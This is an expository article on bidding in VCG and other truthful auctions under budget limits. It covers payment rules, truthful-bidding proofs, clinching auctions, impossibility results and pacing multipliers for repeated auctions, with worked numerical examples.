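# Learned bidding under budget limits in VCG and other truthful auctions

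## VCG auctions, truthful bidding and budget limits

A Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) auction is a sealed-bid auction, for one item or many, in which the auctioneer picks the allocation with the highest total bids and charges each winner the loss that its presence causes the other bidders. It is named after William Vickrey, Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves, who developed the rule in papers of 1961, 1971 and 1973. Its best-known property is that a bidder can do no better than bid its true values, whatever anyone else bids. Software agents now place many bids in repeated auctions, usually under a budget, and adjust those bids based on the payments they observe. These agents often end up bidding something other than their true values, for three separate reasons. The budget can make a truthful bid a poor one, learning can fail to reach truthful bidding even where it would be best, and an agent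 may distort its bids on purpose to exploit other agents that are learning.

Facebook has sold advertising space through VCG auctions, and display-advertising exchanges have long used the single-item version, the second-price auction, in which the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. *Optimal Bidding in Repeated Wireless Spectrum Auctions with Budget Constraints* (Khaledi and Abouzeid, 2016) proposes VCG auctions for leasing radio channels to small operators, and *Inference Auctions* (Harris, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) proposes them for deciding whose requests a busy language model serves first. Budgets are common in markets like these. *Monotonicity, Revenue Equivalence and Budgets* (2014) cites the view that every firm in the US spectrum auction of July 1994 probably had one, and notes that search-advertising platforms require bidders to enter a budget with their bids.

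### The allocation and payment rule

Each bidder reports a bid for every bundle of items it might receive. The auctioneer computes the allocation X with the highest total bids. Now fix one bidder, and write O(X) for the sum of what all the *other* bidders bid for the bundles they get under X. The fixed bidder pays

p = max O(Y) − O(X),

where the maximum runs over every feasible allocation Y. The first term is the most the others could have had, by their own bids, if this bidder had bid nothing. The second is what they actually get. A bidder that wins nothing pays nothing, since X is then already the best allocation for the others.

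Textbooks often describe the first term as the outcome "without" the bidder, but Harris and colleagues point out that removing the bidder can cause problems. In their auction for language-model requests, deleting a user's requests changes which schedules are possible, and the platform would then owe money to some users. Setting the bidder's bids to zero avoids this.

Suppose an auctioneer sells two identical units to three bidders. Bidder A values a first unit at 10 and a second at 6. Bidder B wants one unit and values it at 8, and bidder C wants one and values it at 5. If all three bid their values, A and B win one unit each with the two highest bids, 10 and 8. If A bid zero instead, B and C would win the units, for a total value of 8 + 5 = 13. The others get only 8 when A bids its values, so A pays the difference, 13 − 8 = 5. If B bid zero, A would win both units, worth 16 to it. The others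 get 10 when B bids its value, so B pays 16 − 10 = 6.

Lahaie and Lubin (2026), in *Iterative Vickrey Auctions via Linear Programming*, write the same payment as the bidder's value minus its marginal contribution, which is the amount it adds to the total value. A raises the total from 13 to 18, so it gains 5 and pays 10 − 5 = 5. B raises it from 16 to 18, so it gains 2.

*The Lovely but Lonely Vickrey Auction*, by Ausubel and Milgrom, describes a simpler way to calculate payments when the units are identical. A bidder that wins K units pays the sum of its rivals' K highest rejected bids. A pays 5, which is C's rejected bid, and B pays 6, which is A's rejected bid, so two winners can pay different amounts for identical units. If every bidder wants at most one unit and k units are on sale, all winners pay the (k+1)th highest bid, which is the rule in Khaledi and Abouzeid's channel auctions.

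The shortcut requires that each additional unit be worth no more to a bidder than the one before. Ausubel and Milgrom give a case with two spectrum licences where this fails. One bidder will pay $2 billion for the pair and nothing for a single licence, while two others will each pay $2 billion for one. The two others win, and each pays zero because the remaining bidders get $2 billion of value in total whether or not that winner takes part.

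The formula also covers items that differ. *A Practical Guide to Budget Pacing Algorithms in Digital Advertising* (Chen, 2025) gives an example with two ad slots, clicked by 20% and 10% of viewers, and three advertisers that value a click at $100, $40 and $20. The first advertiser takes the better slot and pays $6 each time its ad appears. The second takes the other slot and pays $2. Chen notes that the advertising industry more often uses the generalised second-price auction, which charges each winner the next-highest bid per click. The first advertiser would then pay $8 each time its ad appears, and truthful bidding is generally not optimal.

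### Why truthful bidding is a dominant strategy

A strategy is dominant if it does at least as well as any other against every possible set of rival bids. The proof for VCG takes a few lines. Let v(X) be the fixed bidder's true value for its bundle under X. Its gain is its value minus its payment:

v(X) − p = v(X) + O(X) − max O(Y).

The last term depends only on the other bidders' bids, so this bidder's report cannot change it. The report matters only through the choice of X, and the bidder wants the X that maximises v(X) + O(X). The auctioneer chooses the X that maximises b(X) + O(X), where b is the bid. If the bidder sets b equal to v, the two objectives are the same. No other report can do better, whatever the rivals bid and whatever their reasons.

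In the example, if A raised its second bid from 6 to 9, it would win both units and pay 8 + 5 = 13. The units are worth 16 to A, so it would gain 3, compared with 5 from bidding truthfully. If A cut its first bid to 4, it would win nothing.

*Recognizing Dominance through Local Improvement* (2026) studies small bid increases in the identical-units case. When bids are whole numbers, raising the bid on one unit from a to a + 1 changes the bidder's gain only if the price it faces for that unit is exactly a, and the change is then its value for the unit minus a. A small increase can therefore help while the bid is below the value and can hurt once it is above. Most such increases change nothing, so an agent that has to learn its best bid from payments gets little information.

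An auctioneer cannot easily keep bidding truthful without VCG payments. Ausubel and Milgrom prove that, under a mild condition on the range of possible values, VCG is the only direct auction that makes truthful reporting a dominant strategy, always allocates efficiently and has no payments by or to losers.

### What the proof assumes

The proof rests on four premises, and much of what budgets do to bidding comes down to which of them fail.

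The proof that truthful bidding is optimal in a VCG auction assumes, among other things, that the bidder maximizes value minus payment, which economists call quasi-linear utility. The theorem therefore doesn't cover a bidder that gives no weight to leftover money, even if its funds are unlimited.

The dominance of truthful bidding also assumes that the bidder can pay any amount up to its value. A truthful bidder never pays more than its value for what it wins, but the payment may well exceed its budget. Rothkopf (2007), in *Thirteen Reasons Why the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves Process Is Not Practical*, recalls advising a bidder that valued a spectrum licence at $85 million but could finance only $65 million. The bidding stopped at $65 million, and the seller could not tell that the bidder's value was higher. Ausubel and Milgrom add that a budget limit on bids can remove the dominant-strategy property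 even where the price charged could never exceed the budget.

The proof also assumes that the auction is isolated. Rothkopf borrows an example from the computer scientist Adam Juda in which this assumption fails even without a budget limit. Alice mixes concrete and values one ton of sand before Wednesday at $1,000. A seller will hold a second-price auction for one ton on Monday and another on Tuesday. If Alice were sure that Tuesday's price would be $700, she should not bid above $700 on Monday, because she could gain $300 by waiting. Each auction is truthful on its own, but bidding $1,000 in both would be a mistake.

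The last premise is that the bidder knows its value. Rothkopf cites work by Larson and Sandholm on auctions where bidders must spend effort to estimate what an item is worth to them, and where no reasonable dominant strategy exists. Advertisers are in a somewhat similar position because the value of showing an ad depends on the chance of a click, which, Chen notes, is usually estimated by a machine-learning model. Budget limits don't cause this difficulty, though a learning agent may face both at once.

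### Three kinds of budget

All the budgets at issue are hard: the bidder can never exceed them. They differ in how many auctions they cover.

A budget for one auction breaks only the assumption that the bidder can afford to pay its value. This matters little for a bidder that wants a single unit, whose best bid, according to Khaledi and Abouzeid, is the smaller of its value and its budget. When several units or items are on sale, a simple cap like this is not enough to restore the theorem's guarantee, and the bidder may have no dominant strategy.

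A total budget over many auctions breaks the isolation premise as well, because money spent in one auction is unavailable in later ones. Khaledi and Abouzeid show this with a two-round example. An operator has a budget of 6 and values a channel at 6, and the price is 5. It bids truthfully, wins, gains 1 and earns 1 in income from using the channel, which leaves it with 2. In the second round, a channel is worth 7 to it but costs 3, which it cannot pay. Had it bid low in the first round, it would have gained 4 in the second. Capping bids at the money in hand would not have helped, because the truthful bid of 6 was within the budget at the time.

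If a budget is refilled before each auction and nothing carries over, spending in one auction no longer affects later ones, and only the limit within each round remains. Lotfi and Ghrayeb (2026), in *Strategic Bidding in 6G Spectrum Auctions with Large Language Models*, simulate this version alongside a fixed total budget. They correctly treat the refilled case as a sequence of independent single auctions, but they also treat it as nearly free of budget limits, which is more doubtful. Each refill covers about one channel at the reserve price of 1.2, while bidders value a channel at 1.0 to 3.5, so a bidder with a value of 3 cannot bid that much. The fixed budget is 15 for 20 rounds, enough for twelve channels at the reserve price and fewer if competition raises the price.

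Some models combine these kinds of budget limit. In Khaledi and Abouzeid's model, operators have a starting budget and receive a fixed income after every win. Unspent money still carries over, so the rounds remain linked.

### The repeated auction

In the standard model for a total budget, a bidder takes part in T auctions in a row and can pay at most B in total. Its target spend, γ = B/T, is the average amount it can pay per auction. Before auction t, the bidder sees its values for that auction and knows its remaining budget, Bₜ. It then bids, learns what it has won and what it must pay, pₜ, and enters the next auction with Bₜ − pₜ.

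Some work calls γ the "per-round budget", but it is an average, so a bidder may spend three times γ in one auction if it spends less in others. With a refilled budget, the bidder cannot shift spending between auctions in this way.

A VCG payment never exceeds the winner's own bid, so a bidder can keep to a hard budget by never bidding more than it has left. Harris and colleagues build this into their autobidder, software that bids for a user from stated values and a budget. It multiplies all the user's values by the same factor, and bids zero whenever the resulting bids total more than the remaining money.

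Studies differ in how much the bidder learns after each auction, which strongly affects what it can work out. The autobidder in *Inference Auctions* uses only its own payment. Khaledi and Abouzeid's operators see whether they won and what they pay, so a loser does not see the price that beat it. Lotfi and Ghrayeb's language-model bidders see past clearing prices as well as their own earlier bids and results.

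Nobody in these models knows future values or rival bids in advance. Harris and colleagues assume that each auction's values, requests and competing bids are independent draws from one unknown distribution, which suits a stable workload. The assumption is hard to defend when rivals also learn, because their bids then depend on past auctions.

### What the bidder is trying to maximise

A utility maximiser wants the largest total of value minus payments that its budget allows. This is the bidder assumed in the VCG proof, with a spending limit added. Khaledi and Abouzeid study this type of bidder, as do Harris and colleagues. A value maximiser wants the largest total value that its budget allows and places no value on leftover money.

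In the last auction of a run, a bidder with 10 left in its account can pay 9 for an item worth 4. A utility maximiser declines and keeps its 10, while a value maximiser buys the item. The value maximiser breaks the quasi-linear premise, so truthful bidding is not its best policy, and only the budget limits its bids.

Advertising campaigns often take this form. In Chen's running example, a LinkedIn advertiser has a fixed budget, say $1,000, and wants as many clicks as possible between a start date and an end date. *Learning vs. Optimizing Bidders in Budgeted Auctions* (2026) models a learner of the same type. The learner scales its bids by a factor. A higher factor wins it more value but also makes it pay more, so the best factor is the one at which its expected payment uses up the budget.

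### The truthful benchmark

Studies of learned bidding compare it with the bids, outcomes and payments that result when every bidder bids its true value. This truthful benchmark has two versions, one in which bidders cap their bids at their remaining budgets and one in which they don't, and the two can differ widely. In the three-bidder example without caps, A and B win units they value at 18 in total, and the auctioneer collects 11. If A has a budget of 4, this outcome is impossible because A would owe 5. With A's bid capped at 4, the units go to B and C, who value them at 13 in total and pay 4 each, so the auctioneer collects 8.

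Harris and colleagues use the uncapped version when measuring how much total value scaled bids lose. Lotfi and Ghrayeb's truthful bidders each have a budget of 15 and drop out once they have spent it.

A budgeted bidder could earn more than either version. In Khaledi and Abouzeid's two-round example, truthful bidding gains 1 and holding back gains 4. Harris and colleagues therefore judge their autobidder by its regret, which is how much more the best bids in hindsight would have earned within the same budget.

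## Budgets within a single VCG auction

Capping bids at the budget works for a single item but not for several units. With several units, the cap can make a bidder lose the bundle it most wants, and its best bids depend on what the other bidders do.

### One item: the smaller of value and budget

Che and Gale (1994), in *Auctions with Budget-Constrained Buyers*, note that in a second-price auction for one indivisible item, bidding min(v, B) is a dominant strategy for a bidder with value v and hard budget B. If the bidder wins, it pays the highest rival bid, p. It wants the item when p is below v and can pay when p is at most B. A bid of min(v, B) wins when both conditions hold and loses otherwise.

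Suppose a bidder has a value of 10 and a budget of 6. If the highest rival bid is 5, the bidder wins, pays 5 and gains 5, just as it would with unlimited funds. If the highest rival bid is 8, the bidder loses, and no other bid would help because winning would cost 8, which is more than its budget.

Che and Gale add a small penalty for reneging, since otherwise a bidder could bid more than it has and walk away if the price was too high. Ties can also give a bidder a reason to misreport its budget. *Improved Efficiency Guarantees in Auctions with Budgets* (Lu and Xiao, 2014) gives an example with two bidders, each with a value of 2 and a budget of 1, competing for one unit of a divisible good that the auctioneer sells as a single lot. If both report truthfully, both capped bids are 1, and an even tie-break gives each bidder a one-half chance of gaining 2 − 1 = 1. If one of them reports a budget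 of 1.5 instead, it wins for certain, still pays the rival's bid of 1, and gains 1.

Without budget limits, a tie does no harm because the price equals the tied bidder's value, so winning is worth no more than losing. But a bidder tied at its budget is strictly better off winning. Overstating isn't safe either, because if two bidders both report 1.5, they tie again and the winner owes more than it has. In Che and Gale's model, wealth varies continuously, so such ties almost never occur. Lu and Xiao wanted an auction that was always truthful, so in one version they charge the winner about 5% more than the second-highest capped bid and cancel the sale if the winner's own capped bid doesn't cover that.

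The capping rule also extends to many items if each bidder wants only one particular bundle. *Modified VCG Mechanisms in Combinatorial Auctions with Budget Constraints* (Le, 2014) proposes "truncation VCG", in which the auctioneer caps every reported value at the bidder's budget and then runs an ordinary VCG auction. Le proves that, barring ties, such bidders do best by reporting their values and budgets truthfully. Each of them either gets its bundle or doesn't, so one capped value per bidder is enough.

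### Several units: a range of reasonable bids

A bidder that could use either one unit or two must decide how its bids on the two packages relate to each other, and a budget can make it impossible to bid both at their true values. Janssen, Karamychev and Kasberger (2015), in *Budget Constraints in Combinatorial Clock Auctions*, work out which bids remain sensible. Let v_max be the bidder's value for its most valuable package and v its value for some other package. They find that it should bid min(v_max, B) on the most valuable package and, on the other, any amount b with

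max{min(v_max, B) − (v_max − v), 0} ≤ b ≤ min(v, B).

Their proposition assumes that any bid might turn out to decide the allocation. A bid is weakly dominated if some other bid is never worse and sometimes better, which is true of every bid outside the range and none inside it.

If the budget B covers v_max, the range contains only the truthful bid, v. If B is less than v_max, the range for a package worth less than B is v_max − B wide, or narrower if the lower end is cut off at zero. Bidding at the top of the range on every package gives the bidder the best chance of winning something. Bidding at the bottom keeps the true differences in value between packages, which improves its chance of winning the best one if it wins at all.

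Janssen and colleagues illustrate the choice with four identical units and three bidders. Bidder 1 values one unit at 5.9 and two at 12, gets nothing from further units, and has a budget of 9. Under the formula, it bids 9 for two units and anything from 2.9 to 5.9 for one. It doesn't know whether it faces a weaker or a stronger pair of rivals. In the weaker pair, bidder 2 values one unit at 5 and two at 9.5, and bidder 3 values them at 5 and 8. In the stronger pair, bidder 2 values one unit at 3.5 and two at 10, and bidder 3 values them at 4 and 9.5. Both rivals bid truthfully, and third and fourth units add too little to their values to affect the result.

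Without bidder 1, the weaker rivals would take two units each, worth 9.5 + 8 = 17.5. If bidder 1 wins two units, the rivals get one each, worth 10 in total, so bidder 1 pays 7.5. If it wins one, they get units worth 9.5 + 5 = 14.5, so bidder 1 pays 3. Against the stronger rivals, the same calculation gives a price of 9.5 for two units and 5.5 for one.

| Bids for one unit and for two | Against the weaker rivals | Against the stronger rivals |
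|---|---|---|
| 5.9 and 12 (true values) | two units for 7.5, gain 4.5 | two units for 9.5, which it cannot pay |
| 2.9 and 9 | two units for 7.5, gain 4.5 | nothing, gain 0 |
| 5.9 and 9 | one unit for 3, gain 2.9 | one unit for 5.5, gain 0.4 |

No bid within the budget is best against both the weaker and the stronger rivals. If bidder 1 bids 9 for two units, it wins two against the weaker rivals only if it bids less than 4.5 for one unit, and it wins anything against the stronger rivals only if it bids more than 5.5 for one unit. A bid between 4.5 and 5.5 is the worst choice, since it wins one unit against the weaker rivals and nothing against the stronger ones. Unlike a VCG bidder without a budget, bidder 1 therefore has to estimate how likely it is to face the weaker rivals. It should bid low for the single unit if it thinks that chance is above one in five, and high otherwise.

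The last row of the table shows the result of capping each bid at the budget, which was the right strategy for one item. Against the weaker rivals, this loses a unit that bidder 1 could have bought for less than its budget. The same capping makes truncation VCG untruthful once bidders can use more than one bundle. The auctioneer would turn bidder 1's true report into bids of 5.9 and 9, and bidder 1 would gain 1.6 more by reporting 2.9 for a single unit.

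Janssen and colleagues class bids above the budget, such as the true values in the first row, as dominated. But here these bids match the best result against the weaker rivals, and no safe bid does as well in every case where they are affordable. Bidder 1 should still avoid them because it can't rule out the stronger rivals, and no gain elsewhere can offset a payment above a hard budget.

A cap can also change what other bidders pay. In another of their examples, a seller offers six lots in one frequency band and three in a second band to three bidders with identical values. Each bidder values two lots in the first band plus one in the second at 45, three plus one at 49, and three plus two at 52. If all bid truthfully, each wins two plus one and pays (52 + 49) − (45 + 45) = 11. If one of them instead has a budget of 45, it bids only 45 on the two larger packages. The allocation stays the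 same and the capped bidder still pays 11, but the other two now pay 7 each for the same package, even though the capped bidder's budget is about four times the price it pays.

### Bidding above the budget

Regulators in several countries have sold mobile spectrum through combinatorial clock auctions. The auctioneer first raises prices round by round, and bidders announce what they would buy at each price. The auction ends with a sealed VCG stage, in which the rules restrict each bidder's bids to amounts consistent with its earlier demands. A bidder that sees its rivals' demands can therefore calculate the most it could have to pay.

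This can resolve bidder 1's dilemma in the four-unit example. Suppose the price has reached 4 and bidder 3 has just cut its demand from two units to one. Under the auction's rules, bidders 2 and 3 can then add at most 5 and 4 respectively for a second unit in the sealed stage. Two units can therefore cost bidder 1 at most 5 + 4 = 9, exactly its budget. It can safely bid more than 9 for them and keep the true difference between its bids for one unit and for two. In a plain sealed-bid VCG auction, bidder 1 would not have this information.

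The same information lets a bidder raise its rivals' payments. Janssen and colleagues assume that a bidder cares first about its own gain but, between outcomes with equal gain, prefers its rivals to pay more. They return to the two-band example and give all three bidders a budget of 23. If nobody bids above 23, each wins two lots plus one and pays nothing, because the capped bids are the same on every package large enough to affect payments. One bidder can then bid 40 on the package of three plus two, knowing from the earlier rounds that this bid cannot win. The other two now pay 17 each, while the bidder that raised its bid still pays nothing.

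If all three do this, all three pay 17. A bidder may go further and place large bids that could win, counting on its rivals not to do the same. Janssen and colleagues find a family of equilibria in which one aggressive bidder pays as little as 19 while the other two pay their whole budget of 23. If two bidders both play the aggressive role from the equilibrium where it pays 19, they win the large packages and owe 40 and 25, which neither has. The motive for such bidding is spite, and the budget limits how far it can safely go. There is some sign of it in practice. Comments by the Austrian telecoms regulator can be read as describing many bids on very large packages that bidders were unlikely to win and that raised the prices others paid.

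### What no auction can achieve when budgets are private

All these difficulties might belong to VCG payments in particular, and a different payment rule might avoid them. Dobzinski, Lavi and Nisan (2012), in *Multi-unit auctions with budget limits*, prove that this hope fails under quite natural requirements. They consider a number of identical units and bidders who each have a constant value per unit and a hard budget, both known only to the bidder. If two or more units are for sale, no auction satisfies all of these conditions:

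- **Truthfulness.** Reporting one's true value and true budget is a dominant strategy.
- **Determinism.** The auctioneer does not use a lottery to decide who gets what or who pays what.
- **Individual rationality.** No bidder pays more than its units are worth to it, and none pays more than its budget.
- **No positive transfers.** The auctioneer never pays out more than it takes in overall.
- **Pareto optimality.** No other outcome would make someone better off, counting the auctioneer, without making anyone worse off.

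The last condition replaces the VCG goal of maximising total value, which no truthful auction can reach once budgets bind. For identical units, it requires that the auctioneer allocate every unit and that no winner could profitably resell one to a bidder who values it more and still has the money. Giving every unit free to the bidder with the highest value meets both requirements, so the condition is easy to satisfy on its own. It is harder to satisfy in a truthful auction, because every bidder would claim the highest value under that rule.

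Without the two conditions on payments, an auctioneer could make the budgets irrelevant by running a VCG auction that pays each losing bidder the total value of the others.

### The clinching auction

If budgets are public, one auction satisfies every condition. It is a version of the clinching auction that Lawrence Ausubel designed for bidders without budget limits. The auctioneer raises the price per unit from zero. At each price, a bidder demands as many units as its remaining money can buy, or none once the price reaches its value. Whenever a bidder's rivals together demand fewer units than remain, that bidder buys, or "clinches," the difference at the current price, so it may pay different prices for identical units.

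Without budgets, this procedure gives the VCG outcome. In the earlier example of two units and bidders with values of 10 and 6 (A), 8 (B) and 5 (C), bidder C drops out at a price of 5. B is then A's only competitor and wants just one unit, so A clinches the other at 5. At 6, A stops wanting a second unit and B clinches the last one. These prices equal the VCG payments.

With budgets, bidders' demands change as they spend. Suppose two units are for sale. A poorer bidder values each at 20 and has a budget of 10, while a richer bidder values each at 30 and has a budget of 14. Once the price passes 5, the poorer bidder can afford only one unit, so the richer bidder clinches the other at 5 and has 9 left. Both then compete for the remaining unit until the price reaches 9, when the richer bidder can go no higher. The poorer bidder clinches the unit at 9 and gains 20 − 9 = 11.

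If the auctioneer knows the budgets, bidders can misreport only their values. A bidder's reported value sets the price at which it leaves the auction. The bidder gains on units it clinches at prices below its true value and loses on units it clinches at higher prices, so it should leave when the price reaches its true value.

This fails when budgets are private. Suppose the poorer bidder overstates its budget as 12. It then appears able to buy two units until the price reaches 6, so the richer bidder pays a higher price of 6 for the first unit and has only 8 left to bid on the second. The poorer bidder wins the second unit for 8, which its true budget covers, and gains 12 instead of 11.

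Dobzinski and colleagues prove that no auction meets all the conditions when budgets are private. Any auction that did would also meet them with public budgets. For two bidders with public budgets, they show that only the clinching auction meets the conditions, apart from ties and a few special pairs of budgets. But a bidder can gain by overstating its budget in the clinching auction, so no auction works for two bidders with private budgets. The result extends to more bidders because an auction for more bidders could be turned into one for two by adding dummy bidders with no money and no value for the good.

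### Giving up one of the conditions

The clinching auction depends on a constant value per unit as well as public budgets. *On Multiple Round Sponsored Search Auctions with Budgets* (2011) proves that the impossibility returns, even with two identical items and public budgets, if each bidder privately values a second unit less than the first. Bidders then exaggerate their values for extra units to use up their rivals' budgets. *Combinatorial Auctions with Budgets* (2010) extends the positive result to items that differ, where each bidder wants only items from a certain set. This extension holds only if those sets are public.

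*Incentive Compatible Budget Elicitation in Multi-unit Auctions* (Bhattacharya, Conitzer and colleagues, 2009) allows budgets to be private when the good can be divided into any shares. It proves that a bidder in the clinching auction for such a good never gains by understating its budget, so the auctioneer only has to discourage overstatement. The auctioneer could ask for proof of funds, such as a bank statement, or randomise the payment. If a bidder reports a budget of 12 and owes 8, the auctioneer charges it 12 with probability two thirds and nothing otherwise. The average payment is still 8, but a bidder whose true budget is 10 has a two-thirds chance of a bill it cannot pay.

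When units are indivisible, a bidder can also gain by understating its budget. Bhattacharya and colleagues give an example with four units and three bidders who value each unit at 3 and have budgets of 6, 5 and 4. If the bidder with a budget of 4 reports it truthfully, it can win a unit only at a price of 3 and gains nothing. If it reports 3, it clinches a unit at 17/6 and gains 1/6. Bhattacharya and colleagues therefore run the auction as though the good were divisible and treat each bidder's share as its probability of winning all the units. Truthful reporting is then best on average over the lottery's outcomes, but a bidder with a small share will usually win nothing.

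Truthful auctions are possible without Pareto optimality, but they sometimes sell less than they could. Borgs, Chayes and colleagues (2005), in *Multi-unit Auctions with Budget-constrained Bidders*, prove under standard assumptions that no non-trivial truthful auction always sells every item. They offer a truthful auction that may leave some items unsold, but its revenue approaches the maximum as each budget becomes small relative to that revenue. Lu and Xiao combine their adjusted second-price rules with a scheme that splits bidders at random into two groups and uses each group's reports to set the other's price, so no bidder can affect its own price. The auction's guarantee is weak, at 1/34 of the best possible total value on average, with each bidder's value capped at its budget.

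Other designs are only partly truthful. The "Vickrey with Budgets" auction in *A near Pareto optimal auction with budget constraints* (Hafalir, Ravi and Sayedi, 2011) gives bidders no reason to understate a value or a budget, but they may still gain by overstating either. Le's second proposal, "budget VCG", chooses the allocation with the highest total value among those whose VCG payments every bidder can afford. If no allocation qualifies, nothing is sold. Under this rule, bidders have no reason to misreport their budgets, though they may still gain by misreporting their values.

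The four-unit example contradicts Le's description of budget VCG as never leaving a truthful bidder worse off. Suppose bidder 1 has its budget of 9 and the stronger rivals have ample funds. Bidder 1 cannot afford two units, so the auctioneer gives two units to bidder 2 and one each to the others. Bidder 2's VCG payment is the highest total value the others could have had without it, 12 + 9.5 = 21.5, minus the 5.9 + 4 = 9.9 they actually get. Bidder 2 therefore pays 11.6 for units worth 10 to it. This happens because bidder 1's budget rules out the best allocation, but bidder 2's payment is calculated as if that allocation were available.

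Truthful bidding is easier to recover when every bidder's value is large compared with the budgets. Dobzinski and colleagues describe a proportional-share auction for a divisible good, in which each bidder pays its whole reported budget and receives a share of the good equal to its share of the total reported budget. Bidders with budgets of 10 and 30 would get a quarter and three quarters. A bidder that understates its budget saves money but gets less of the good. It loses more than it saves if its value for the whole good is at least the total budget divided by its rivals' share of that total. In this example, the threshold is 53.3 for the bidder with a budget of 10 and 160 for the bidder with a budget of 30. A bidder with a smaller value would do better to report less than its full budget.

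## The best bid when one budget covers many auctions

In a single auction for several units, a budget can leave a bidder with no bid that is best against every set of rivals. When one budget covers a long run of small auctions, the bidder can follow a simpler rule and divide every value by the same number, set by how scarce money is, then bid the result. This rule depends on assumptions that can fail, and it doesn't carry over to auctions that all close at the same moment.

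### Deriving the bid

Start with second-price auctions, and suppose for now that the bidder can see every price in advance. In auction t it values the item at vₜ, and the highest rival bid is dₜ, which is what it pays if it wins. Let xₜ be 1 if it wins and 0 if it doesn't. A utility maximiser with a total budget B wants to

maximise Σ (vₜ − dₜ)xₜ subject to Σ dₜxₜ ≤ B.

This is a knapsack problem, as *The Best of Many Worlds* (2020) points out. The bidder is packing items of different sizes (their prices) into a container of limited size (its budget). The Lagrangian method drops the limit and charges for the use of the budget instead. Each unit spent incurs an extra charge of μ, and the bidder gets a credit of μB at the start:

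L = Σ (vₜ − dₜ)xₜ + μ(B − Σ dₜxₜ) = μB + Σ [vₜ − (1 + μ)dₜ]xₜ.

Each auction has its own term in the sum, so the budget no longer links the auctions. L is largest when the bidder wins exactly those auctions in which vₜ is at least (1 + μ)dₜ. The bidder pays dₜ for a win, and spending that money reduces its gains from other auctions by μdₜ.

The condition is the same as dₜ ≤ vₜ/(1 + μ). In a second-price auction, a bid of vₜ/(1 + μ) wins when dₜ is below the bid and loses when it is above, so the bidder needs to know μ but not the price in advance. The bidder's pacing multiplier is α = 1/(1 + μ).

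If truthful bidding fits within the budget, μ is 0 and α is 1. Otherwise μ has to be just high enough for spending to fall to B. No other strategy can then do better. For any purchases that fit within the budget, B − Σ dₜxₜ is zero or more, so the bidder's gain is at most L, and therefore at most the maximum of L. If the purchases that maximise L use up the budget exactly, their gain equals that maximum.

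*Multi-Channel Auction Design in the Autobidding World* (2023) proves without a Lagrangian that using one multiplier for every auction is optimal. As the multiplier rises from zero, the bidder wins items in order of price per unit of value, lowest first, until the budget runs out. Any other way of spending the same budget would replace some of these items with ones that cost more per unit of value.

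### Four auctions and a budget of 8

Suppose a utility maximiser with a budget of 8 enters four second-price auctions one after another. It never bids more than it has left, and it wins ties, as *The Best of Many Worlds* assumes.

| Auction | Value | Highest rival bid | Value ÷ price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 7 | 1.43 |
| 2 | 6 | 2 | 3.00 |
| 3 | 8 | 4 | 2.00 |
| 4 | 3 | 2 | 1.50 |

A truthful bidder capped at its remaining budget bids 8 in auction 1, wins, and pays 7. It has 1 left, which is too little to win anything else, so it earns 3 in total. If it instead multiplies its values by α = 0.68, it bids 6.8 in auction 1 and loses. It then bids 4.08 and 5.44 in auctions 2 and 3 and wins both for a total of 6. That leaves 2, so the cap lowers its last bid from 2.04 to 2, which is just enough to win. It spends 8 and earns 4 + 4 + 1 = 9.

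Any multiplier α from 2/3 up to, but not including, 0.7 gives the same result. The corresponding μ is greater than 3/7 (about 0.43) and at most 0.5. For example, α = 0.68 corresponds to μ ≈ 0.47.

| Multiplier α | Auctions won | Spent | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 to 1 | 1 | 7 | 3 |
| 2/3 to just under 0.7 | 2, 3 and 4 | 8 | 9 |
| 1/2 to just under 2/3 | 2 and 3 | 6 | 8 |
| 1/3 to just under 1/2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |

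The Lagrangian confirms that no strategy could earn more than 9. With μ = 0.5, the credit μB is 4, auction 2 adds 6 − 3 = 3, and auction 3 adds 8 − 6 = 2, for a total of 9. Auction 4 adds 3 − 3 = 0, and winning auction 1 would lower the total.

The two ends of the range for μ are what the bidder would lose with one unit less of budget and gain with one unit more, if it could buy fractions of items. It would lose 0.5 by giving up half of auction 4, or gain 3/7 by buying a seventh of auction 1. *The Parity Ray Regularizer for Pacing in Auction Markets* (2021) describes the fully informed bidder this way, buying in order of value per unit of price until its budget is gone or the ratio falls to 1.

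### Value maximisers

A value maximiser's objective is Σ vₜxₜ, so its Lagrangian is μB + Σ (vₜ − μdₜ)xₜ. The bidder should win when vₜ is at least μdₜ, which it does by bidding vₜ/μ. *Auto-bidding and Auctions in Online Advertising* (Aggarwal, Badanidiyuru and colleagues, 2024) gives one formula for both utility and value maximisers. With only a budget limit, it reduces to v/(w + μ), where w is the weight the bidder gives to money, which is 1 for a utility maximiser and 0 for a value maximiser.

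With a budget of 8, a value maximiser in the four auctions would use the same multipliers and win the same three items. Its μ would be higher by exactly 1, between 10/7 and 1.5. The two types of bidder make the same choices because both rank the auctions by value per unit of price and both spend the whole budget.

Utility maximisers and value maximisers bid differently when money is plentiful. Suppose both have a budget of 20, and there is a fifth auction with a value of 3 and a price of 4. The utility maximiser bids its true values, wins the first four auctions for 15 and keeps 5. The value maximiser also buys the fifth item, for which it must bid at least 4/3 of its value. It bids above its value whenever μ is below 1, meaning that the last unit of money buys less than one unit of value. If a value maximiser can afford everything, μ falls to zero and v/μ has no finite value. It should then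 bid high enough to win, within its budget.

Many advertisers also require total value to be at least as large as total spending. In *A Field Guide for Pacing Budget and ROS Constraints*, Balseiro, Bhawalkar and colleagues (2023) show that the best bid for a value maximiser with both limits is v(1 + λ)/(μ + λ), where μ and λ are the shadow prices of the budget and the added condition. The bid is still proportional to value. A bidder may pay more than its value in one auction if it has a surplus from others.

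### Why one multiplier is enough in a truthful auction

The same reasoning covers any truthful auction. A bid b wins x(b) and costs p(b), and the bidder wants to maximise v·x(b) − (1 + μ)p(b). Dividing by 1 + μ doesn't change the best bid, and it turns the objective into [v/(1 + μ)]·x(b) − p(b). This is the objective of an unbudgeted bidder with a value of v/(1 + μ), so the best bid in a truthful auction is v/(1 + μ).

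In a VCG auction for several units, the bidder therefore divides its value for every bundle by 1 + μ. Take bidder 1 from the four-unit example, who values one unit at 5.9 and two at 12. If it faces a long run of such auctions and μ is 0.5, it bids 3.93 and 8. Against the weaker rivals, one unit costs 3 and two cost 7.5, so these bids win one unit. This is the right purchase because the second unit would add 6.1 in value and 4.5 in payment, and 4.5 of the budget is worth 6.75. When the budget covered only one auction, the bidder could sensibly keep the true difference of 6.1 between its two bids, but here that difference is also divided by 1 + μ.

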